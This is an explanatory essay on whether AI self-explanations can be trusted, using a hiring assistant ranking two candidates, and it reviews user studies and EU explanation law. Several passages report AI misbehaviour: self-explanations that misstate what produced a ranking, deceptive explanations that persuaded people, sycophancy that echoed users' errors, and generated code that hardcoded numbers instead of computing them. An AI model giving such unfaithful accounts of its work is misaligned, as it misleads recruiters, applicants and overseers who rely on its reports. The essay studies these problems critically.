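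The assistant should therefore decline only to state an untested cause as fact, and still answer the parts of the question it has evidence for. If the recruiter wants to know whether B is the stronger candidate, the assistant can compare both résumés with the job advertisement. If she wants to know what the assistant did, it can show her the log. If she needs to know what caused the ranking, perhaps because A has complained, it should refer her to somebody who can rerun the ranking on altered résumés.

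### How recruiters might react

None of the experiments described in the preceding sections tested a refusal, but some suggest how people might respond to one. In the study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system, and a refusal could lose the provider business in the same way.

Refusals might also encourage people to ask more questions, as unsupported wrong answers did in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. This would help the recruiter only if the assistant could answer the next question usefully.

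When Sun and colleagues added a sentence of doubt to a model's reasoning, people became less willing to accept its answers. Similarly, a recruiter who reads "I can't verify why I ranked A lower" might doubt the ranking as well as the explanation, and conclude that the order is arbitrary. The employer could reduce this risk by separately providing any accuracy figures from tests of the ranking.

A test of Sarkar's reply would need at least four groups of recruiters. The first would see an ordinary explanation, the second only the refusal, the third only the arguments for and against, and the fourth would see the full reply. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the refusal and label add anything to the arguments. Each recruiter would judge the candidates and could also write down why she thinks the assistant ranked A lower. If those who saw the full reply named B's longer experience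 as the cause as often as those who saw an ordinary explanation, the refusal would have failed at its main purpose.

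## Can explanations be limited to claims that can be checked?

An employer that finds refusals too unhelpful can instead use a format that allows only statements people can check in practice, such as a quotation from a résumé or a prediction of how the assistant would rank a different résumé. But a statement can be easy to check and still reveal nothing about the model.

### Citations and claim-by-claim evidence

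The simplest rule requires the assistant to quote a source for every statement. Ordinary software can search the résumé to confirm that the quoted words are there, but not that they support the statement. For example, the assistant could quote a real line about a three-month placement to support a claim of four years' work.

A more thorough approach splits an answer into separate claims and looks for evidence for each one. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) does this for researchers who question a language model about scientific papers. Before the session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the claims from every paragraph of the papers. When a user asks a question, one run of the model writes an answer, another splits the answer into claims, and further runs match these with claims from the papers. The interface shows which of the answer's claims have a match. It also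 lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out, which ordinary citations cannot do. A recruiter with a similar tool could see that the assistant never mentioned A's certificate.

Language models do most of this checking, so the marks can be wrong. On biomedical abstracts that people had annotated, the extraction step recovered 88 percent of the claims. It recovered 62 percent on a second dataset, but an older language model had written that dataset's reference claims, and some may have been poor. The evaluation did not cover the matching step, which determines whether users see a claim as supported.

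To find out whether the extra detail helps, the researchers recruited scientists and engineers at NASA and analysed the results of 26 of them. Each participant edited two drafts that Gemini had written about papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a simpler interface that linked sentences in the model's answers to passages in the papers.

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail |
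|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to the draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. People trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its draft as before, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues call a gap between trust and behaviour.

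The conditions gave people little chance to act on their doubts. The researchers asked participants to aim for about twenty minutes per task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to process a new question. One participant wrote that they relied on the AI more because time was short. PaperTrail also annotated the model's answers in a chat window, not the draft that participants were editing, so they had to apply any doubts about the answers to the draft themselves.

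The amount of editing also doesn't show whether people relied on the draft too much, because nobody graded the final texts and people are right to leave a sound paragraph alone. The study is reasonable evidence that detailed provenance can lower trust and convenience, but it can't show whether people made more or fewer mistakes.

*PaperTrail* compared detailed evidence with simpler evidence. The Theta experiment is more informative about whether showing evidence is better than showing none. In it, Kim and colleagues found that sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people vetting AI-generated answers, some with known errors. People who saw a few passages that a search tool had retrieved did about as well as those who saw the full document, and worked faster. People who saw a language model's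 explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on the explanation too much and were less accurate. An employer would therefore do better to show recruiters the relevant lines of a résumé than a model's opinion of those lines.

A citation supports a statement without showing that the model used the source. PaperTrail looks for matches after the model has written its answer, so it would find a match even if the model hadn't used the source.

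### Descriptions written by ordinary code

The "grounded utterances" that Sarkar recommends come from a project he worked on. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes an add-in for Microsoft Excel that lets people analyse a spreadsheet by typing requests in English. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, turns each request into a short Python program, and the add-in runs it. A separate program then follows fixed rules to translate the code into numbered steps in English. Users never see the code, but they can edit the steps and submit them as a new request.

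In their example, a journalist asks for the average length of each astronaut's missions. Codex writes code that divides the astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", a label for Space Shuttle flights, appears in the list of missions. This fails for anyone who flew on other spacecraft. The add-in describes the step as "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions", so the journalist can spot and correct the mistake. If she had asked a language model to explain the calculation, it might have replied that the hours were divided by the number of missions, which sounds right and would have hidden the error.

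The format guarantees that the description follows from the code that ran. The translator could contain a bug, but programmers can find and fix it, and the same code always produces the same description. The translator handles only part of the Python language, so some programs get no description.

Liu and colleagues also fed the descriptions back to Codex as new requests. The new code gave the same output as the original about 85 percent of the time. That figure measures how well the descriptions work as commands, not how accurate they are, because Codex could generate the wrong code from an accurate description.

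The steps don't explain why Codex counted "STS", and Liu and colleagues say they are not trying to explain why the model produced its output.

In a study with 24 people, half used the add-in with these descriptions and half used a version that gave general advice on writing requests. Everyone completed all three tasks, and neither the time taken nor the number of attempts differed significantly between the groups. Based largely on what participants said and did as they worked, Liu and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people better understand what the system could do and how to phrase requests. They did not measure whether the descriptions helped people reject wrong results.

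The hiring assistant could use this format wherever its decision takes the form of code. If it filtered applicants with a database query, a fixed program could display "Removed applicants with less than three years' experience." But if a language model ranks candidates by reading their résumés, there is no short program to translate.

An employer might be tempted to have a language model write the description because the prose would be smoother. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested a version of this idea. They used a conventional statistical model to forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and then used a method called SHAP to divide each forecast among its inputs:

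forecast = base value + sum of the contributions of all inputs

A reader can check that the contributions add up. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned them into fluent prose, then acted as judges and estimated how far off each forecast was. The judges were right 41.7 percent of the time with the figures alone and 39.2 percent with the prose added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. When the inputs were unusual, the prose seemed to make the judges less likely to flag an unreliable forecast.

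These results may not apply to people. The judges were language models that already had the figures, whereas a recruiter who can't read a table of contributions might learn something from the prose. She would still need the original figures beside it, because a language model can leave out or distort figures when it restates them.

For an assistant that takes actions, a log entry is the equivalent of a grounded utterance. A fixed template can turn each recorded action into a sentence such as "Opened B's portfolio at 10:42." The log is good evidence only if the assistant cannot edit it and every action passes through the software that keeps the log.

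Even a complete log records only what the assistant did, not whether a file it opened affected the ranking. If a language model summarises the log, each sentence of the summary should link to the entries that support it.

### Predictions that someone can test

The employer could require the assistant to state its reasons as predictions, such as "With five more years' experience, A would have ranked higher." Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that models often get the size of the necessary change wrong, so the employer should test a prediction before anyone relies on it. The test has five steps:

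1. Write down exactly what the stated reason predicts. Here, A should rank above B if she has nine years of experience instead of four.
2. Run the original comparison 20 times without changing anything, to see how often the order flips by chance.
3. Change only A's experience and run the comparison another 20 times.
4. Compare how often the order flips in the two sets of runs.
5. Restore the original résumé, change something the explanation did not mention, such as A's name, and repeat the test.

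The results might look like this. All the counts are invented.

| Version of A's résumé | Runs in which A ranked first | Range compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 of 20 | 1% to 32% |
| Nine years' experience | 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% |
| Different name | 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% |

The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, which are wide because 20 runs is a small sample. Even so, the prediction clearly failed, because A stayed below B in 17 of the 20 runs where she had nine years of experience. The difference between three flips and two is no evidence that the extra experience had any effect. There is strong evidence that the name had an effect, since a gap as large as 15 flips to two would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand tests.

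Experience may still have mattered. Suppose A is five points behind B on an imaginary scale, and her name lowers her score by eight points. If five more years of experience would add three points, she would still be two points behind, whereas changing her name would put her three points ahead. "A has less experience" would then be a true but minor part of the explanation. The employer could look for such effects by changing the experience and the name together, or by having the assistant score each candidate to reveal smaller shifts.

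It is also hard to change only one thing. Five more years of experience means extra jobs or earlier dates, which may make A seem older. If her graduation date stays the same, the résumé may describe an impossible career. Similarly, a name can suggest sex, ethnicity and age at once. A flip shows that the new name made a difference, but not which association was responsible. Testing several names would help separate them.

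Herrewijnen and colleagues describe other ways altered inputs can mislead. Removing a comma can change a model's output, and an unnatural text may lead to a refusal. Models have also continued to judge the sentiment of a text after researchers removed every word that expressed it. Replacing A's work history is safer than deleting it, because the assistant might fill the gap with an assumption. Having a language model rewrite the résumé is also risky, because models can favour text that a language model wrote. A useful control is an edit of similar size that should make no difference, such as rewording the description of a hobby.

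Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable for judging whether self-explanations are faithful. Their objections are strongest when someone uses a flip to infer how the model reasoned. The employer is asking only whether names affect the order. If replacing A's name reliably reverses the order, and harmless edits of similar size do not, the employer has found a real dependence on names, even without knowing what produces it inside the model.

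Cost limits how often an employer can do this. Testing ten features for each of 300 applications, with 20 runs per feature, takes 60,000 runs before any controls. Testing many features also produces false alarms. If 20 features have no effect, tests at the usual significance level will still flag one on average. Employers would do better to test a random sample of rankings regularly and investigate fully when a candidate complains.

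None of the user studies described so far showed people the results of reruns, so it is unclear how well recruiters would understand them. Unlike the assistant's own prediction, a report of the reruns would be a record of a test, and the employer could at least write it in plain terms: "We gave A nine years' experience and ran the ranking 20 times. She came first in three."

### Arguments for and against the answer

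The assistant can also present the best cases for and against its answer side by side. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 80 people, who each judged 20 factual claims. Half of the claims were true, but all were written to be deceptive.

ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, received ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. Some participants saw its verdict and an explanation. Others saw one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false, which Si and colleagues call a contrastive explanation. Other groups saw the passages, the passages with the verdict and its explanation, or only the claim. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78 percent of the claims.

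| Display | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

In these new calculations of d′, anyone who reached the same conclusion as ChatGPT counts as having accepted its verdict, even in groups that never saw it.

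The two-sided arguments significantly reduced over-reliance. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people were correct 56 percent of the time when they saw both sides and 35 percent when they saw the one-sided explanation. But they did significantly worse on claims that ChatGPT got right, and d′ hardly changed. This suggests that the two-sided display mostly removed the influence of ChatGPT's verdict and did not make people better at recognising when it was wrong.

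Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of correct verdicts, and people's accuracy in each column stays the same, switching from one side to both changes their overall accuracy, in percentage points, by:

21 × (1 − p) − 14 × p = 21 − 35p

The result is zero when p is 0.6, so the two-sided display would lower people's overall accuracy for a model that is right more than 60 percent of the time.

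In Si and colleagues' study, people in the two-sided group most often decided by choosing whichever argument seemed stronger (42 percent of cases). That is risky when a model can argue well for something false. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The evidence put him fifth, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim simply gave his rank as third, and it misled some participants.

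In another 27 percent of cases, both paragraphs supported the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, and people used this as a clue. A newer model that can always produce two polished arguments might remove that clue.

People's overall accuracy was about the same with the passages (73 percent) as with the one-sided explanation (74 percent), but they took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. Adding the explanation to the passages did not save time. With only 16 people in each group, the differences in d′ among the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish which is best.

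No one appears to have repeated this experiment directly. Palod and colleagues also found that two-sided arguments seemed to help people judge answers, though their study was small too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after either a debate between AI systems or a consultation with a single one. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after the debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after the consultation. The gain of about 7 points over people's first judgements is a fairer measure of what debate added than a comparison with consultation, which slightly lowered accuracy.

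Researchers also use "contrastive" for explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one the person was likely to make, as in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). If the recruiter had expected A to come first because of her certificate, such an explanation would address the certificate.

A two-sided explanation guarantees only that the recruiter sees some objection to the ranking. Neither argument is evidence of what produced the ranking. She can check the objection more easily if each argument has to quote the résumés, and then she is relying on the quotations.

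### When the stated steps produce the answer

Another design makes the explanation part of the process that produces the answer, whereas the formats so far add something to an answer the model produces in its usual way. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model translates a question into a program with comments in English. A separate, deterministic solver then runs the program to get the answer. Logic-LM, from the same year, works similarly but translates problems into formal logic. The Excel add-in that Liu and colleagues built also uses this design, because the code it describes is the code that calculates the result.

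In hiring, the language model could fill in a form for each candidate with her years of relevant experience and whether she holds the certificate. A fixed program would then award one point per year and two points for the certificate. Candidate A, with four years and the certificate, would score 6, and candidate B would rank first with 7. The recruiter could repeat the sum and check each entry against the résumé. She could also calculate exactly what would have changed the order. A would have tied with one more year of experience and ranked first with two.

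In this design, "A has less experience" can be a faithful explanation of the last stage, since the program can access only the form. A's name can't affect the addition, but it could still affect the form, for instance if the model counted freelance work as relevant for one name but not another. The employer can test for this by swapping the names and comparing the forms, which is easier to interpret than comparing rankings because every entry should stay the same.

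The guarantee therefore covers only what happens after the model has written the program or filled in the form. Even then, code that runs may not calculate anything. When one of Liu and colleagues' participants asked for average flight hours per mission, Codex wrote a program that contained a ready-made list of numbers, beginning with 1653.5, 190 and 167, instead of calculating them. A hiring form has the same weakness if it includes an entry such as "communication skills: 3 out of 5", because readers can check the sum but not how the model chose the 3.

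Many chat assistants now routinely write and run code, but this does not make their explanations faithful. The model usually reads the code's output and then writes a reply, which can misreport the result or add reasons that played no part in it. To keep the guarantee of faithfulness, the product has to display the program's output directly.

Such a pipeline also requires the employer to decide in advance which criteria count and how much. This works better for checking a minimum requirement than for judging which of two careers shows more promise. A fixed formula can also be unfair, but the recruiter and the candidate can see how it scores candidates and object to it.

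### What each format lets the reader verify

| Format | What the reader can verify | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and matched claims | Whether a source supports a statement | Whether the model used the source |
| Description written by ordinary code | What the generated code did | Why the model wrote that code |
| Action log | Which files the assistant opened and which commands it ran | Whether a file it opened affected the answer |
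| Prediction tested by reruns | How often a particular change alters the answer | The effect of changes nobody tested |
| Arguments for and against | Any facts that either side cites | What produced the answer |
| Executed steps | Whether the inputs are accurate and the steps lead to the answer | Why the model chose those inputs or steps |

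## Do timing, labels and required effort change how people use an explanation?

A quotation from a résumé protects the recruiter only if she reads it. A designer can choose when the explanation appears, what the recruiter must do before seeing it, and what heading goes above it, without changing its content. Her employer can also teach her about language models before she starts.

### Making people think before they see the advice

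Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick, habitual judgement just as someone is about to make it. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis can do this. The hiring assistant could make the recruiter rank the candidates before seeing its advice, make her wait for the advice, or show it only when she asks.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested these three designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of cases it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, an error participants could catch by comparing the list with the photograph.

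In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence. The forcing designs had people answer before seeing the advice and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for it, or showed it only if they clicked a button.

| Measure | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: accepted its choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
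| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance when people chose which ingredient to replace. Over-reliance on the whole decision, which included choosing the replacement, fell from 30 to 26 percent, but this drop was not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, people using any of them still did worse than people without AI.

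Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67 percent with forcing. By the same rough calculation, people became more cautious but also somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, as measured by d′, which rose from about 0.2 to 0.5.

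Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Average trust and liking did not differ significantly between the ordinary and forcing designs, though people found the forcing designs more complex. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Someone inclined to trust AI might rate the system highly and also do worse when it is wrong, whatever the design.

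Ratings did fall significantly among the half of participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The researchers also conclude that this half benefited more, which is true of the whole decision. But when the AI was wrong, both halves improved about equally at picking the right ingredient, one from 8 to 29 percent and the other from 9 to 26 percent.

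Experiments with language models are less encouraging. Sun and colleagues found no effect from showing a rationale at once, after a delay or on demand, but the answers were apparently all correct, so there was no over-reliance to reduce. Bo and colleagues tested implied answers, which left readers to draw the conclusion themselves, and found that these also made people less likely to follow good advice. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, the group that had to press a button to see the answer solved the fewest problems, but that group also used a different model.

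Asking the recruiter for her ranking first creates another risk if the language model can read it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that users' errors carried over into an AI's responses, which worsened both its feedback and the users' final performance. The employer should keep the recruiter's ranking out of the model's input until the model has produced its own. Otherwise the recruiter may mistake a repetition of her own view for independent support.

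### When checking is worth the effort

People may skip an explanation because reading it takes as much work as solving the problem. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, a person checks when:

chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting it > effort of checking

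On this view, explanations have often failed to reduce over-reliance because they saved people too little effort. The researchers tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where finding the exit unaided was hard, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help at any size, because people had to trace them through the maze. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

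People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. If a quarter of the AI's answers are wrong, checking is worth at most 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.25 cents at the lower one. A recruiter whose employer counts only how many applications she processes is closer to the one-cent case.

A line from the résumé shown beside the matching job requirement is easy to check, like the highlighted route in the mazes, while a long reasoning trace takes more effort, like the written directions. But every wrong route in the mazes contained a visible error, whereas an explanation such as "A has less experience" shows no error even if A's name reversed the ranking.

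Some people don't check even when it is easy. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions on a page that had both a chatbot and a web-search button. A browser extension recorded the sites they visited. 82 people consulted at least one website other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 did so for none. The choice depended far more on the person than on the question, and people who trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere. An employer that wants every recruiter to see a piece of evidence should put it on the page rather than behind a link.

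### Turning reasons into questions

An assistant can also present the same information as a question. The hiring assistant might write, "A has four years of relevant experience. Does this job need more?" The recruiter then has to decide for herself whether experience is a good reason to prefer B.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Participants recognised flawed statements significantly more often when the AI asked them questions than when it gave explanations or when they got no feedback. According to the project description from the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, the questions also made people keener to check other sources.

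The AI in this experiment was always correct, so the result doesn't show whether questions protect people from bad advice. A mistaken assistant could ask a leading question, and that risk deserves testing because language models can argue well for false claims. In an experiment with 589 people, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) found that people were persuaded more by deceptive explanations than by honest ones. These deceptive explanations also raised belief in false headlines more than simply stating that the headline was true.

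A question also directs attention. If the assistant asks whether four years of experience is enough, the recruiter may think harder about experience but not about whether A's name affected the ranking.

### Friendly wording and labels such as "thinking"

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot's tone affects how readily people accept its answers. Half of their participants used a neutral chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The other half saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones.

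Warm wording roughly doubled the odds that someone would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.030). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds. The researchers conclude that warmth amplifies over-reliance. However, the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people agree with the chatbot more whether it is right or wrong. Warm wording had no significant effect on people's accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

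Human-like wording can also help when it expresses doubt, as first-person hedges did in a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues detected no effect from an "AI, not human" banner.

These experiments changed the tone of answers or added a notice, but they did not vary the heading above a reasoning trace. They are therefore only indirect evidence of how labels like "thinking" or "reasoning" affect readers. Recommendations about such labels rest mostly on argument. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, put "explanation" in quotation marks because what the field calls explanations may not meet the standards of genuine scientific explanation. Sarkar's word "exoplanation" serves a similar purpose.

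Their concern applies to the hiring assistant's headings. "Thinking" suggests a record of a mental process, and "reasoning" suggests that the displayed steps led to the ranking. "Text generated before the ranking" is duller but accurate. The heading "Points in favour of this ranking" above a post-hoc explanation would avoid the causal claim in "Why I ranked A lower". The employer would still have to test whether recruiters notice the heading and understand it differently.

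### Does a short lesson help?

An employer might prefer to train recruiters once instead of changing every screen. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a brief lesson on 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, which took them 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then decided whether to accept ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematics puzzles, half of which were wrong.

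| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 |
| Lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 |

The acceptance rates for right answers and the d′ values are calculated from the published error rates. Students who read the lesson rejected right answers significantly more often, but they did not accept wrong answers significantly less often. The lesson may have made them more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. With so few students, chance could easily explain the difference in d′.

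Students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. The lesson may not have taught the part most relevant to catching errors. Puppart and Aru also found that students who took longer over answers tended to reject more of them, whether the answers were right or wrong. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to doubt that a delay alone would improve judgement.

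Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. They also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI-literacy training improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

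Training can also change what people type. After Koyuturk and colleagues taught people about AI and how to write prompts, the AI's responses repeated fewer of the participants' incorrect rankings, but errors still carried over. The researchers conclude that training may not be enough without changes to the system. Training for recruiters could include practice on past applications with known errors, so that they learn to recognize a miscounted year or an unsupported claim.

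### The costs of extra effort

A 30-second delay before each of 300 rankings would add two and a half hours. Requiring the recruiter to rank every pair of candidates first could use up most of the time she bought the assistant to save. Buçinca and colleagues warn that people may resist systems that demand this effort. If recruiters start entering random rankings to get past the screen, the employer pays for the extra time without getting any protection.

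As the assistant improves, people lose more accuracy by rejecting good advice. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and appears to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80 percent of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide for hiring, where accepting one unfair ranking may do more harm than rejecting several sound ones.

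Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The hiring assistant could ask for the recruiter's own ranking when repeated runs disagree, or when software cannot find a quoted line in the résumé, although neither signal would reveal a consistent effect of A's name.

Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, a page of design guidance, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users. To do this, the employer could also ask the recruiter for her own ranking before she sees the assistant's advice, in a random sample of ordinary cases. Comparing it with her ranking afterwards would show how often the advice changes her ranking. If experienced recruiters also reviewed those cases without seeing the advice, the employer could estimate how often the change was for the better.

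## When does the law require more than a disclaimer or a refusal?

The measures described so far protect the recruiter, who can question the assistant and reread the résumés. Candidate A, who didn't get the job, can do neither. Suppose she asks the employer why, and it replies that an AI system produced the ranking and that such systems cannot explain themselves. If A has a legal right to reasons, that reply doesn't satisfy it, because the duty to explain falls on the employer that chose the system, regardless of what the model can report about itself.

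Whether she has such a right depends on where she applied and how the employer reached its decision.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they must receive | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Since August 2026 or from December 2027 (unsettled) |
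| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | The system's capabilities and limits | From December 2027 for hiring and credit |
| US Regulation B | An applicant refused credit | The specific principal reasons | In force for decades |
| California's SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots | A notice that the chatbot is not human | Since January 2026 |

### The procedure "actually applied"

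The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Anyone subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation's introductory recitals give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

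The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she sought an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information made her look like a very good credit risk, so the explanation was readable but didn't fit the decision.

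The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from explaining it. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency had described to CK, the agency had to explain how the real result came about.

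The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An employer therefore cannot end the matter by telling A that its ranking instructions are confidential.

"Actually applied" is close to what researchers mean by "faithful". On that reading, an employer could not satisfy the GDPR by forwarding the assistant's reply that A has less experience, because nobody has shown that this reply describes what produced the ranking. This is an interpretation, since the case concerned a credit score and the court did not discuss language models.

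The judgment bases the right to an explanation on the person's need to understand the reasons for a decision before she contests it. An employer could argue for a less demanding reading, under which it need only say that it gave the model A's résumé, the advertisement and a set of instructions, and followed the resulting order. That account would be accurate, and the employer could prove it from its records. It would also identify which of A's data the system received, as the judgment requires. But if changing A's name reverses the ranking, an account that leaves this out gives her little to contest.

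Under the judgment, a national court could find it sufficient, for profiling like CK's, to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This suits language models fairly well, because an employer that uses one to rank applicants can rerun the ranking on altered résumés. The employer should not rely on the model's own prediction of what would change, since such predictions are often wrong. The judgment does not specify which changes a company has to test, so an employer might truthfully tell an applicant that "two more years of experience would have put you first" and omit the effect of her name.

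The Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not make that list a general requirement. A person may therefore be entitled to a true explanation without receiving the information needed to check it. A data protection authority can check it, because the GDPR lets the authority obtain all the information it needs for its work.

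### Does a recruiter in the loop remove the right?

This GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to exclude the hiring assistant's case because a recruiter makes the final choice. If she reads both résumés and weighs them herself, A probably can't use the right.

The answer is less clear if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking. In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By analogy, a ranking that recruiters seldom question might also count as the decision, though this extension to hiring is not settled law. Over-reliance could therefore have legal consequences for the employer, and records of how often recruiters depart from the ranking could become evidence.

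Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

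The employer can describe the system's role from its own records, and a self-explanation from the model would add nothing. It could write, "The assistant ranked 300 applications. A recruiter read the top 40, and yours was 112th." The main elements of the decision are harder to describe. If a recruiter read A's résumé and rejected her, the reply should give the recruiter's own reasons, and the model's stated reasons may be irrelevant. If nobody read it, the ranking effectively decided the outcome, and the employer has to find out why the system ranked her where it did.

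Article 86 doesn't define "main elements", and it has no phrase like "actually applied". An employer might therefore argue that giving the official criteria and A's position in the ranking is enough. That could be right where the criteria determined the order. But it is hard to see how an explanation could be "meaningful" if it cited experience when A's name had made the difference. Courts will have to settle how much Article 86 requires.

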